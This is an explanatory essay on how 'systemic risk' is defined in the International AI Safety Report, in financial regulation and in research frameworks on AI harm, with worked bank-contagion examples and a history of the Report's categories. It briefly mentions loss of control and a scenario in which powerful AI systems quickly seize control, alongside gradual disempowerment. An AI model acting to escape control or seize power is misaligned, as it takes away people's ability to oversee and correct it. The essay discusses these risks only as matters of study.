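# What "systemic risk" means in the International AI Safety Report, in EU law, in finance and in research on AI harms

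## The Report, and the older meaning of systemic risk in finance

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It has had three editions so far: an interim one in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second full one in February 2026.

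Over 30 people write the Report, most of them from universities and research institutes. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, comment on the drafts, as do AI companies and civil society groups. The writers keep full discretion over the text and make no specific policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, which its second edition defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model is a trained program, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. A system is a product built around one or more models. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with a chat window, some filters and perhaps a search tool. The distinction matters here because thousands of systems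 can contain the same model, even when their users see no connection between them.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use is the use of AI to cause harm on purpose, for instance through fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions occur when AI does not behave as it should and causes unintended harm. They include loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society, and in the 2026 edition they concern jobs and human autonomy.

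The Report's term "systemic risks" is puzzling because the phrase already had a meaning in finance, and EU law on AI uses it in yet another way. To a bank supervisor, it suggests one failure that sets off others until the whole system stops working. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot has been harmed, but no institution has collapsed and her loss has not set off other failures.

### The definition of 2009

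According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the concept gained prominence after the Great Depression and entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a study of interbank payments. Most members of the G20 group of large economies still had no formal definition in April 2009, when their leaders asked for guidance on which financial institutions were systemically important. The guidance came from staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators.

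The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy (production, jobs and spending outside finance).

The conditions exclude a bank failure after which the bank's customers go on borrowing and paying as before. They also exclude a stock market crash that only makes households poorer, even if they then spend much less. The crash becomes systemic if it also weakens lenders and they cut back credit. But "disruption" is a broad term that covers services that become much more expensive as well as services that stop. The original shock may also come from outside finance.

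Systemic risk in this sense involves an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns but has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to others. Left to itself, it therefore takes more risk than is good for the system.

The guidance sets out three criteria for judging how systemically important an institution is. Size is the volume of financial services it provides. Substitutability is the ease with which others could provide the same services if it failed. Interconnectedness is the strength of its links with other institutions, through which its distress makes theirs more likely. A clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, is systemically important because it is hard to replace. It matters even to firms that have lent it nothing, since they could not get the service elsewhere.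 Small institutions can be systemically important as a group if they run similar businesses and get into trouble at the same time.

The staff of the three bodies suggested grades from A to E and a large role for judgment, rather than a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic firms. They did so partly because an institution's importance changes with the state of the economy and partly because firms would game criteria that were too specific.

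### How failure spreads

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five sources of systemic risk: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability, and leverage (a high share of debt in an institution's funding). They wrote the paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole. An invented example with three banks shows how several of these sources work, alone and together.

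Direct contagion spreads through the contracts between institutions. For example, Bank A fails while it owes 10 to Bank B, which recovers 40% of this and loses 6. A bank's equity, which is its assets minus its debts, absorbs losses, but B has equity of only 5, so it fails too. B owes 8 to Bank C. At the same recovery rate, C loses 4.8, but it has equity of 6, so it survives with 1.2 left and the chain stops. If B had recovered more than half of its claim on A, it would have lost less than 5 and survived, and C would have lost nothing.

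Common exposures can spread losses between institutions that have no contract with each other. Suppose B and C own the same kind of bond. When B fails, its liquidators need cash quickly and sell its bonds for whatever they can get, which traders call a fire sale. The price drops by 10%. C holds bonds worth 20 and loses another 2, bringing its total losses to 6.8. This exceeds its equity of 6, so C fails. Neither the loan to B nor the bonds alone would have caused C to fail. A fourth bank that had never lent to any of the others would also take a loss if it held the bonds.

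A run can make a solvent bank insolvent. In the version without the fire sale, C still has equity of 1.2. Its depositors can ask for their money at any time, but C has put most of it into loans that run for years; this is the liquidity mismatch. In normal times, as Cecchetti and colleagues explain, deposit insurance and regulation leave depositors indifferent to their bank's health. B's failure may change that. Depositors who withdraw early get their money and those who wait may not, so even someone who believes that C is sound has a reason to withdraw quickly. To pay depositors who withdraw, C sells loans with a book value of 12 for 10.8. The loss of 1.2 uses up the rest of its equity and makes it insolvent.

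Leverage strengthens these effects. As bond prices fall, lenders ask for more collateral, so an investor who borrowed to buy bonds must sell after a smaller fall than one who owns them outright. Those sales push prices down further.

### Delta-CoVaR

Supervisors would also like a number for how much a given institution's distress goes together with danger to the system. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed one, delta-CoVaR. It starts from value at risk (VaR), a loss that a bank or a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's 99% value at risk over a week is 50 million, it should lose more than 50 million in about one week out of a hundred. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system on the condition that one institution, *i*, is in a particular state. Delta-CoVaR is the difference between two such values:

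ΔCoVaR(*i*) = VaR(system, given that *i* is in distress) − VaR(system, given that *i* is in its median state)

"In distress" means that *i*'s loss equals its own value at risk, and "median state" means that *i* is having a typical week. The system's value at risk uses the same percentage in both cases, say 99%. If it is 900 when *i* has a typical week and 1,400 when *i* is in distress, *i*'s delta-CoVaR is 500.

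An analyst can estimate this from market prices without knowing who owes what to whom, which banks keep confidential. The analyst can then rank institutions and may find one whose distress coincides with far more trouble than its size would suggest.

Delta-CoVaR does not show why a bank's distress coincides with the system's. Bank B would have a high value if its failure dragged others down through unpaid loans, but it could have an equally high value if it had no loans from anyone and held the same bonds as everybody else. Supervisors would want to limit lending between banks in the first case and spread out their holdings in the second, and Delta-CoVaR does not distinguish between the two. The estimate also relies heavily on the worst weeks in the record, of which there are few. The IMF, BIS and FSB warned in 2009 that assessments made from market data in normal times may be of limited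 use in a crisis, because sentiment shifts. A technology that banks adopted last year will barely show up in such data.

### Financial authorities on AI

Cecchetti and colleagues take their notion of AI from the 2025 edition of the Report but keep the financial meaning of systemic risk. They ask how eleven features of present-day AI, such as its speed and opacity, affect the five sources of systemic risk. They judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while concentration among providers and the uniformity of models each contribute to four. They point out that these counts do not measure intensity, so a feature that contributes to two sources may be more dangerous than one that contributes to four.

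Relying on the same AI model gives firms a common exposure. If twenty asset managers buy trading tools from different vendors that all built on the same model, the tools could interpret bad news in the same way and lead all twenty managers to sell the same bonds within minutes. The price would fall, investors with borrowed money would have to sell too, and the tools would treat the fall as further bad news. Because the twenty managers owe each other nothing, a stress test that follows losses from lender to lender, as in the case of banks A, B and C, would miss this danger. Cecchetti and colleagues make this point about the tables of interbank exposures that traditional stress tests use. They also concede that the problem predates AI. The four largest vendors of financial risk management systems already hold more than half of that market, and people in finance learned the same theory from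 the same textbooks.

It is plausible that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, but the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports little empirical evidence that they do. However, few of the authorities the FSB surveyed in early 2025 collect data on such correlations. The survey went to FSB members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Direct measures, e.g. of how AI models interact, do not exist yet, so the FSB suggests proxies, such as the number of institutions that use each popular pre-trained model. It also cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that investors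 rely on ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

Reliance on a few suppliers is easier to observe. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation report, June 2026) describes high concentration among the providers of cloud infrastructure, hardware and foundation models (the large models on which others build). Some firms supply several of these layers at once. A bank with five AI vendors may therefore find that all five depend on the same model in the same cloud. The old test of substitutability identifies this as a single point of failure, a part whose failure disrupts the whole. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed millions of Windows devices and staff had to repair each one by hand.

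Whether an AI outage would be systemic in the 2009 sense depends on what banks use the AI for. If a tool that summarises documents fails for a day, people can read the documents themselves, but if payments or lending decisions run through the AI, financial services stop. In its 2025 work, the FSB found that the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appeared limited in critical functions. By June 2026 it judged that adoption of AI in general had accelerated since 2024, though unevenly. It also drew attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Several agents may interact in ways that nobody anticipated, and people cannot watch so many decisions in real time. The FSB proposes twelve practices, including business continuity plans for when a supplier fails. These are not an international standard, and financial institutions may choose which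 ones to adopt.

In August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about frontier AI, the most capable models, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). According to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026), Bailey called the cyber risk from these models the "most immediate concern" and asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology. The common exposure here is software. If an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in a program that every bank runs, every bank is open to the same attack on the same day.

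Investment in AI also raises concerns about debt. The *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which the European Central Bank (ECB) published in November, describes share prices that depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, AI firms that keep adding debt, and circular financing, in which firms fund one another's purchases and so make real demand hard to gauge. A fall in AI shares would not by itself meet the 2009 definition, which excludes pure losses of wealth, but it could do so through its effects on the credit system. The ECB argues that even banks with little direct stake in AI could suffer through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks.

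Cecchetti and colleagues argue that if AI disrupts labour markets on a large scale, borrowers may struggle to service their debts, inequality and populism may grow, and demand for financial services may change. They say these shifts could all raise systemic risk, but call them highly speculative. They treat unemployment as a possible cause of systemic risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues classify the effects on jobs as a systemic risk whether or not any bank gets into trouble.

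## Frameworks that trace AI harm to society as well as technology

A translator can lose her clients to a chatbot even though the chatbot works as intended and nobody set out to hurt her. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have built frameworks that include such harms. They attribute these harms partly to incentives, institutions and existing inequalities. The words "structural", "societal" and "systemic" recur in their work, but with different meanings.

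### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, then focus on that step too.

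Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider how a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people act. Structural risk is the danger that arises in this way, without misuse or accident. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, the railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a very large war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

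If a danger would hardly fall when a malicious user lost access or an engineer took more care, its cause is probably structural, meaning that it lies in the situation rather than in a single agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. Job losses fit the description. If AI makes it attractive to replace workers, one employer who declines to do so changes little. Similarly, one cautious manager among the asset managers whose tools share a model would not stop the price of the bonds from falling.

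Structural pressure can also help cause what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

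The Uber crash was therefore both an accident and a structural failure. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 framework, "structural" describes a cause, and the structural perspective complements the other two rather than forming a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, concedes that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague. The warning applies to any scheme with three separate categories, including that of Bengio and colleagues, whether or not they took theirs from the 2019 framework.

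### Five groups of sociotechnical harm

A sociotechnical harm is one that a technology produces together with the people, institutions and inequalities around it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews which of these harms computing researchers had described. It is a scoping review, which maps what a field has written and is broader than a systematic review of one narrow question.

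The team first searched a large database of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm" and found 85 articles. They found 125 more works through citations in those articles and searches of other organisations' publications, then excluded 38, leaving 172. Two researchers read each work in full and recorded every harm it described. The team then merged overlapping labels over several rounds until five groups remained.

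| Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about a social group | Searches for first names common among Black people brought up a larger share of adverts with the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white people |
| Allocative harms | A system withholds resources or opportunities from a group | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, which leaves some people fewer homes to choose from |
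| Quality-of-service harms | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal harms | A system damages relations between people or someone's sense of control | A woman whose controlling former partner kept turning up where she was found that a second person was using her car's app |
| Social system harms | Systems damage knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts create the illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

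Researchers had largely agreed on the terms used in the first three groups. Terms for social system harms were much less settled, and Shelby and colleagues had to merge 68 separate labels into that group, compared with 10 for quality of service. The group also covers very different events, with socio-economic harms including both technological unemployment and "flash crashes", in which automated trading fails at scale. A bank supervisor would recognise a flash crash as a possible systemic risk, but not technological unemployment.

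"Social system" here refers to the scale of a harm rather than a distinctive cause, because Shelby and colleagues trace all five groups of harms to the interplay of technology and social power. When a speech recogniser mishears a Black speaker because of whose voices its developers collected, the cause is social, but the harm falls on one person at a time. Social system harms appear at the level of whole societies, and people often feel them indirectly and later.

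### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies a principle from safety engineering to AI testing. Checking the parts of a complex system one by one cannot establish that the system is safe, since some failures come from how the parts and the people interact. The paper therefore proposes three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its components, the human interaction layer covers the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment in which they use it.

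Their worked example, misinformation, has a different measure at each layer. At the capability layer, evaluators can check how often a system's statements are false, for instance by comparing them with Wikipedia. This alone is a poor guide to harm, because hardly anyone will believe some false outputs, such as a generated video of a cat scuba diving.

Evaluators at the human interaction layer test whether AI-generated content deceives or persuades people. They can ask participants to tell real content from synthetic, or measure participants' political views before and after they read AI-generated propaganda. Such studies can also reveal side effects of a remedy. For example, earlier research suggests that labelling some items "fake" may make readers more likely to believe unlabelled items, including false ones.

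The systemic impact layer concerns public knowledge as a whole. Researchers can track trust in the news media across a population, or estimate how much of what people read is synthetic and false. They can do this only after a system is widely used, although forecasts and evidence from similar technologies may give some warning. The layer is needed partly because experiments can easily miss small effects. Suppose one user in a thousand comes away from a chatbot with a false belief about vaccines. A study of 200 users would include no such cases about four times out of five, but 100 million users would include 100,000.

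In this framework, "systemic" is a level of analysis. Evaluators can study the same risk at all three layers, so Weidinger and colleagues do not class misinformation as systemic or as any other kind of risk.

In practice, few safety evaluations of generative AI went beyond testing capabilities. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that of the evaluations the team knew of up to October 2023, 85.6% tested capabilities, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Timing probably explains some of the shortage, as ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. But Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, found the same gap in a more systematic search, which covered more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023. They attribute it partly to habit, since AI developers know automated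 benchmarks well and favour them.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) adds that even the tests with human subjects or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user. They reveal little about how daily chatbot use affects ordinary people. Both surveys stop in 2023, so the shares may have changed since.

### Sorting by cause and by domain

By 2024 there were dozens of competing lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to combine them in one database, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere keeps up to date. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team was worried that people used one name for different risks or different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking personal data or to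 government surveillance.

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks in two ways. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The other sorts risks by the kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, as listed in the *Repository Update* (2025). Neither has a category called "systemic". The repository puts job losses under socioeconomic and environmental harm and loss of autonomy under human-computer interaction, whereas the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition groups these two subjects together as its systemic risks.

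Structural causes fit the database badly. When an employer automates because its competitors have done so, neither "human" nor "AI" describes competition as a cause. Slattery and colleagues code risks as "other" when they arise from the interaction of humans and AI or their source is unclear. This category holds 21% of the risks they coded, and they add that the lists they drew on rarely explain such interactions. Some entries were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which many people would consider a typical systemic risk. Anyone who searches the repository for systemic risks must first decide whether "systemic" refers to a cause or to a harm.

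### Harms that build up slowly

Other researchers have asked whether slow changes could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is the familiar scenario in which powerful AI systems quickly seize control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulative kind as less severe disruptions that build up and weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

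This resembles the failure of Bank C in the earlier example, which could have survived either of its two losses alone but not both. An accumulative catastrophe might likewise begin with fraud, unemployment and distrust of the news, each of which a healthy society could withstand on its own. Both of Kasirzadeh's types are existential, so they cannot be distinguished by scale. The accumulative type is systemic because it is caused by several disruptions combining.

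*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society's main systems through current trends and incentives alone, without any hostile AI or single transformative advance. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated firms, for example, would depend less on its citizens' work and might have less reason to listen to them. In this account, the loss of influence is itself the catastrophe, so no final shock is necessary. The paper's subtitle uses the term "systemic existential risks". "Systemic" here describes both the cause, which is the incentives within economies and states, and the scale, since the loss affects humanity as a whole.

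*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* models such a scenario as a chain of steps in which AI becomes more capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities. On this view, no single system causes the damage, so much of the protection would have to come from how society integrates AI and provides for people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism matters more for the later steps than for the first ones, because firms can replace some workers with the AI they already have, but a society in which human work hardly matters would need AI that does nearly everything better or more cheaply. Both accounts are also arguments about a possible future, and evidence that AI has displaced some workers would support only their first steps.

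### Measuring the harm and assigning it

The main objection to all these frameworks is that they are too broad to use. If a model, a market, a law and people's habits together cause a harm, it is hard to measure how much of it is due to AI or to hold anyone responsible.

Weidinger and colleagues break a broad harm, such as misinformation, into parts that researchers can observe. They recommend using several methods together, including pilot projects, forecasts and comparisons between places that adopted a technology at different times. Rauh and colleagues add that economists, psychologists and ethnographers already have the methods needed. Shelby and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a starting point for spotting harms, but say it would be a mistake to use it alone to quantify how much harm a system may do.

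Some of AI's harms to society are harder to assess than others. Economists can compare AI's capabilities with the tasks in a job, but as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. Studies done after deployment can show more, but they rarely isolate the cause and may come too late to prevent the damage. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to assess, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as human influence over an economy or a state.

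The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That could help a company avoid blame. Weidinger and colleagues address responsibility by dividing up the work of evaluation. They assign the main responsibility for testing capabilities to developers, for studying users to companies that build applications, and for assessing effects on society to governments and other outside bodies. This division does not settle who should pay for any harm.

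Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose collective action. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liability that bind all competitors at once, so that no firm loses by being careful. A structural explanation of the Uber crash therefore need not excuse Uber. No such authority exists between countries, so governments would have to agree on limits and on ways to check and enforce them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider this difficult but possible, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent.

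## The Report's category from 2024 to 2026, and why it stands apart

The Report has had a section on systemic risks since its interim edition, but its subjects have changed. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), covered the same six subjects. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026) kept the section on labour markets, removed the sections on the other five subjects and added one on human autonomy.

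| Subject with its own section under "systemic risks" | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global divide in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

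The research divide is the concentration of AI development in a few Western countries and China. It exists partly because other countries lack computing power, and much of the world may come to depend on those few countries for AI. On the environment, Bengio estimates in the 2025 edition that data centres and data transmission produce about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI uses 10–28% of data centre energy capacity. The Report covers copyright because developers train models on other people's work. Copyright also affects safety research, because companies that face legal uncertainty disclose less about their training data, which makes their models harder for outsiders to study.

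### The definitions and their source

In the interim edition, Bengio attributes systemic risks to the "widespread development and adoption" of general-purpose AI. In a note at the start of the 2025 edition's section on systemic risks, Bengio describes them as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". In a footnote to the 2026 introduction, Bengio and colleagues define them as risks resulting from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". According to both notes, the EU AI Act uses the term differently.

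The 2025 wording is quoted from *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, a 2024 call for grant applications from the AI Security Institute. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the British government. The government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* presents the grants as a way to broaden the institute's remit. The phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" therefore distinguished the new programme from the institute's existing work on what particular models can do.

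The phrase originally described a field of research rather than a class of risks. In the AI Security Institute's example of cyberattacks, a capability test shows whether a model can help an attacker, while research on systemic safety examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to protect it. The institute also invited proposals on AI-generated misinformation. The Report classes both cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion as malicious use, so its category of systemic risks is narrower than the field from which it took its definition.

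The institute's page also links the category to research on sociotechnical harm, citing eight works that include the three-layer evaluation framework by Weidinger and colleagues. It does not cite the 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, although the Report's three categories look much like that article's categories of misuse, accident and structure. The category cannot have begun with this page, because the interim edition already had the same heading when the government announced the grants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

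The 2025 definition requires the risk to be societal, while the 2026 definition requires only that widespread deployment causes it. The later definition can therefore include harm to one person at a time, such as loss of autonomy, where most of the evidence concerns individuals.

### Why these risks stand apart

Bengio sets systemic risks apart in the 2025 edition because they come from widespread deployment and go beyond the risks that individual models' capabilities pose directly. One copy of a model may be enough to help a criminal write malicious code or to give a patient wrong medical advice, but many employers have to use AI before it changes a labour market.

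Systemic risk also differs from the other two categories in a way the definitions do not mention. Malicious use requires an attacker and a malfunction requires a defect, but the translator in the earlier example lost her clients without either. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and test it for errors, but this would not bring her clients back, and she would probably lose more of them if the model became more accurate.

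Systemic risks still depend a great deal on what models can do, although the phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" could be misread to mean otherwise. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that the effect on labour markets will depend in large part on how quickly capabilities improve. The 2026 definition avoids this misreading by referring to "highly capable" AI.

### Evidence from labour markets

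Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about three in five jobs in advanced economies and two in five in emerging economies are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. "Exposed" means that AI can perform or assist with tasks in the job, so the estimate includes people AI makes more productive as well as people it may replace.

Freelance work shows both effects. One study found that four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

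The effects are harder to find in the economy as a whole. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. However, in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers has declined since late 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. A British study found that highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. These findings are compatible because early-career workers in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their numbers may hardly affect total employment.

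The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks AI takes over. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating the relatively expert tasks in a job lowers the skill it requires, so more people can do it but wages fall. Automating the simpler tasks has the opposite effect. If AI drafts a law firm's routine contracts and leaves the difficult ones to people, the firm may pay its remaining lawyers more but need fewer of them, and beginners lose the work they used to learn from.

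Economists disagree about what comes next, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. Even if new jobs fully replaced the old ones, some people would be much worse off. The 2025 International AI Safety Report cites estimates that workers who lose their jobs involuntarily earn 5–30% less after they find new ones, in some cases for as long as 20 years.

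### Subjects that fit the category badly

Privacy is the clearest example of a subject that could have gone in another category. The 2025 edition describes two main ways AI can violate it. A model may unintentionally reveal sensitive information from its training data or its users, which is a malfunction. Malicious actors may also use AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people from large amounts of data, which is malicious use.

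The remaining case is the loss of control over personal data. In the interim edition, Bengio points out that many developers train on public data that contains personal information, without the knowledge or consent of the people concerned. This requires no attacker or technical defect, and it affects a large share of the people who have written online. But it happens during development, before anyone deploys the model.

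Copyright and the environment raise the same difficulty. A developer may copy a novel for training even if the finished model never reaches the public. Training also uses energy whether or not the model gains customers. Meta estimates that training its Llama 3 models emitted the equivalent of 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2024 wording, "development and adoption", covers these cases better than the 2025 wording, which mentions only deployment.

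The interim and 2025 editions both list bias as a malfunction rather than a systemic risk, although its causes are partly social. In the interim edition, Bengio notes that developers train many widely used models mainly on data that over-represents Western cultures. A model that reproduces this imbalance has learned what its data contained, and someone has to decide which learned patterns are useful knowledge and which are undesirable bias.

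There is still a practical case for calling bias a malfunction, because evaluators can measure it in a single model and developers can reduce it there, for instance by changing the training data. But how far the harm spreads depends on how many organisations use the model. Bengio acknowledges this in the interim edition's section on market concentration, warning that a dominant model's biases could spread across many sectors. Bias thus appears in two categories, depending on whether the subject is the model's output or society's reliance on the model.

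### Autonomy as a systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires beliefs and motives of one's own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to understand a situation and make a plan. The 2025 edition discussed workers' autonomy, mainly in connection with software that assigns tasks and monitors staff. The new section covers a much wider range of effects.

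Most of the evidence concerns individuals. In one clinical study, after three months of working with AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The study of doctors fits the category well, because a person's skills can fade even when the AI gives good advice and nobody intends any harm.

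Evidence on chatbots and mental health is less clear. According to OpenAI's data, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07%, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. However, people who already have mental health problems tend to use chatbots more, and Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. Some studies of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional conversation) link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find that use reduces loneliness or has no measurable effect.

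The figure of 490,000 users measures how common a problem is, but not whether it changes how society works. Labour markets differ because a firm that cuts its costs with AI puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.

A loss of human autonomy could have comparable effects. People whose judgement has weakened might supervise AI poorly in critical sectors, which would make institutions less accountable. Many small losses could also add up across the economy and politics until they cross a threshold. Kasirzadeh, one of the edition's writers, describes a similar idea called accumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues call both possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. For now, loss of autonomy counts as systemic because so many people use AI, not because anyone has observed damage to society as a whole.

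The section also leaves out the deliberate use of AI to manipulate people. This harms their autonomy too, but the 2026 edition discusses it under malicious use.

### What happened to single points of failure

Single points of failure came closest of the six original subjects to the financial meaning of systemic risk. In the interim edition, Bengio gives the example of several banks that rely on one model and so inadvertently make similar choices. Another example is an attack that blocks access to a widely used AI service and disrupts the public infrastructure that depends on it.

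The 2025 edition explains why so many organisations end up with the same few suppliers. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company with many customers can spend less per customer than a small rival. It can also use data from its users to improve its next model. If a small competitor does well, a larger company may buy it. The cloud computing on which AI runs is also concentrated in a few companies, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlling 67% of the market at the time.

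Bengio also notes that researchers had no established method for predicting how an AI failure would spread from one sector to others. The calculation with banks A, B and C was possible because each debt and each bank's equity were known. For AI, an analyst would first have to find out which hospitals, banks and agencies depend on which model, and what they would do without it.

Single points of failure do not fit the rule that a systemic risk needs no attacker and no defect, because the disruption starts with a bug (a malfunction) or a cyberattack (malicious use). Only the Report's stated reason, that widespread reliance on one model turns a local failure into a general one, explains why they counted as systemic.

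The subject no longer has its own section in the 2026 edition, but the chapter on risk management still covers it. Bengio and colleagues list reliance on a small number of models among ten challenges for policymakers. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, they write, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. A hospital that keeps a second supplier in reserve may therefore have less protection than it thinks. Fixing a model that many organisations already use is also difficult, because changing it interrupts their work. The 2026 edition also notes that wider adoption since 2025 has increased the number of possible points of failure.

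The Report used to list contagion through shared models as a risk, but now lists it as a reason why risks are hard to manage. The 2026 section on systemic risks doesn't mention it, though a bank supervisor might look for it there.

### "Emerging risks" and the UN panel

Following consultations, the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that carefully reviewing the evidence is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest. Policymakers who act early on such risks may choose measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society unprotected.

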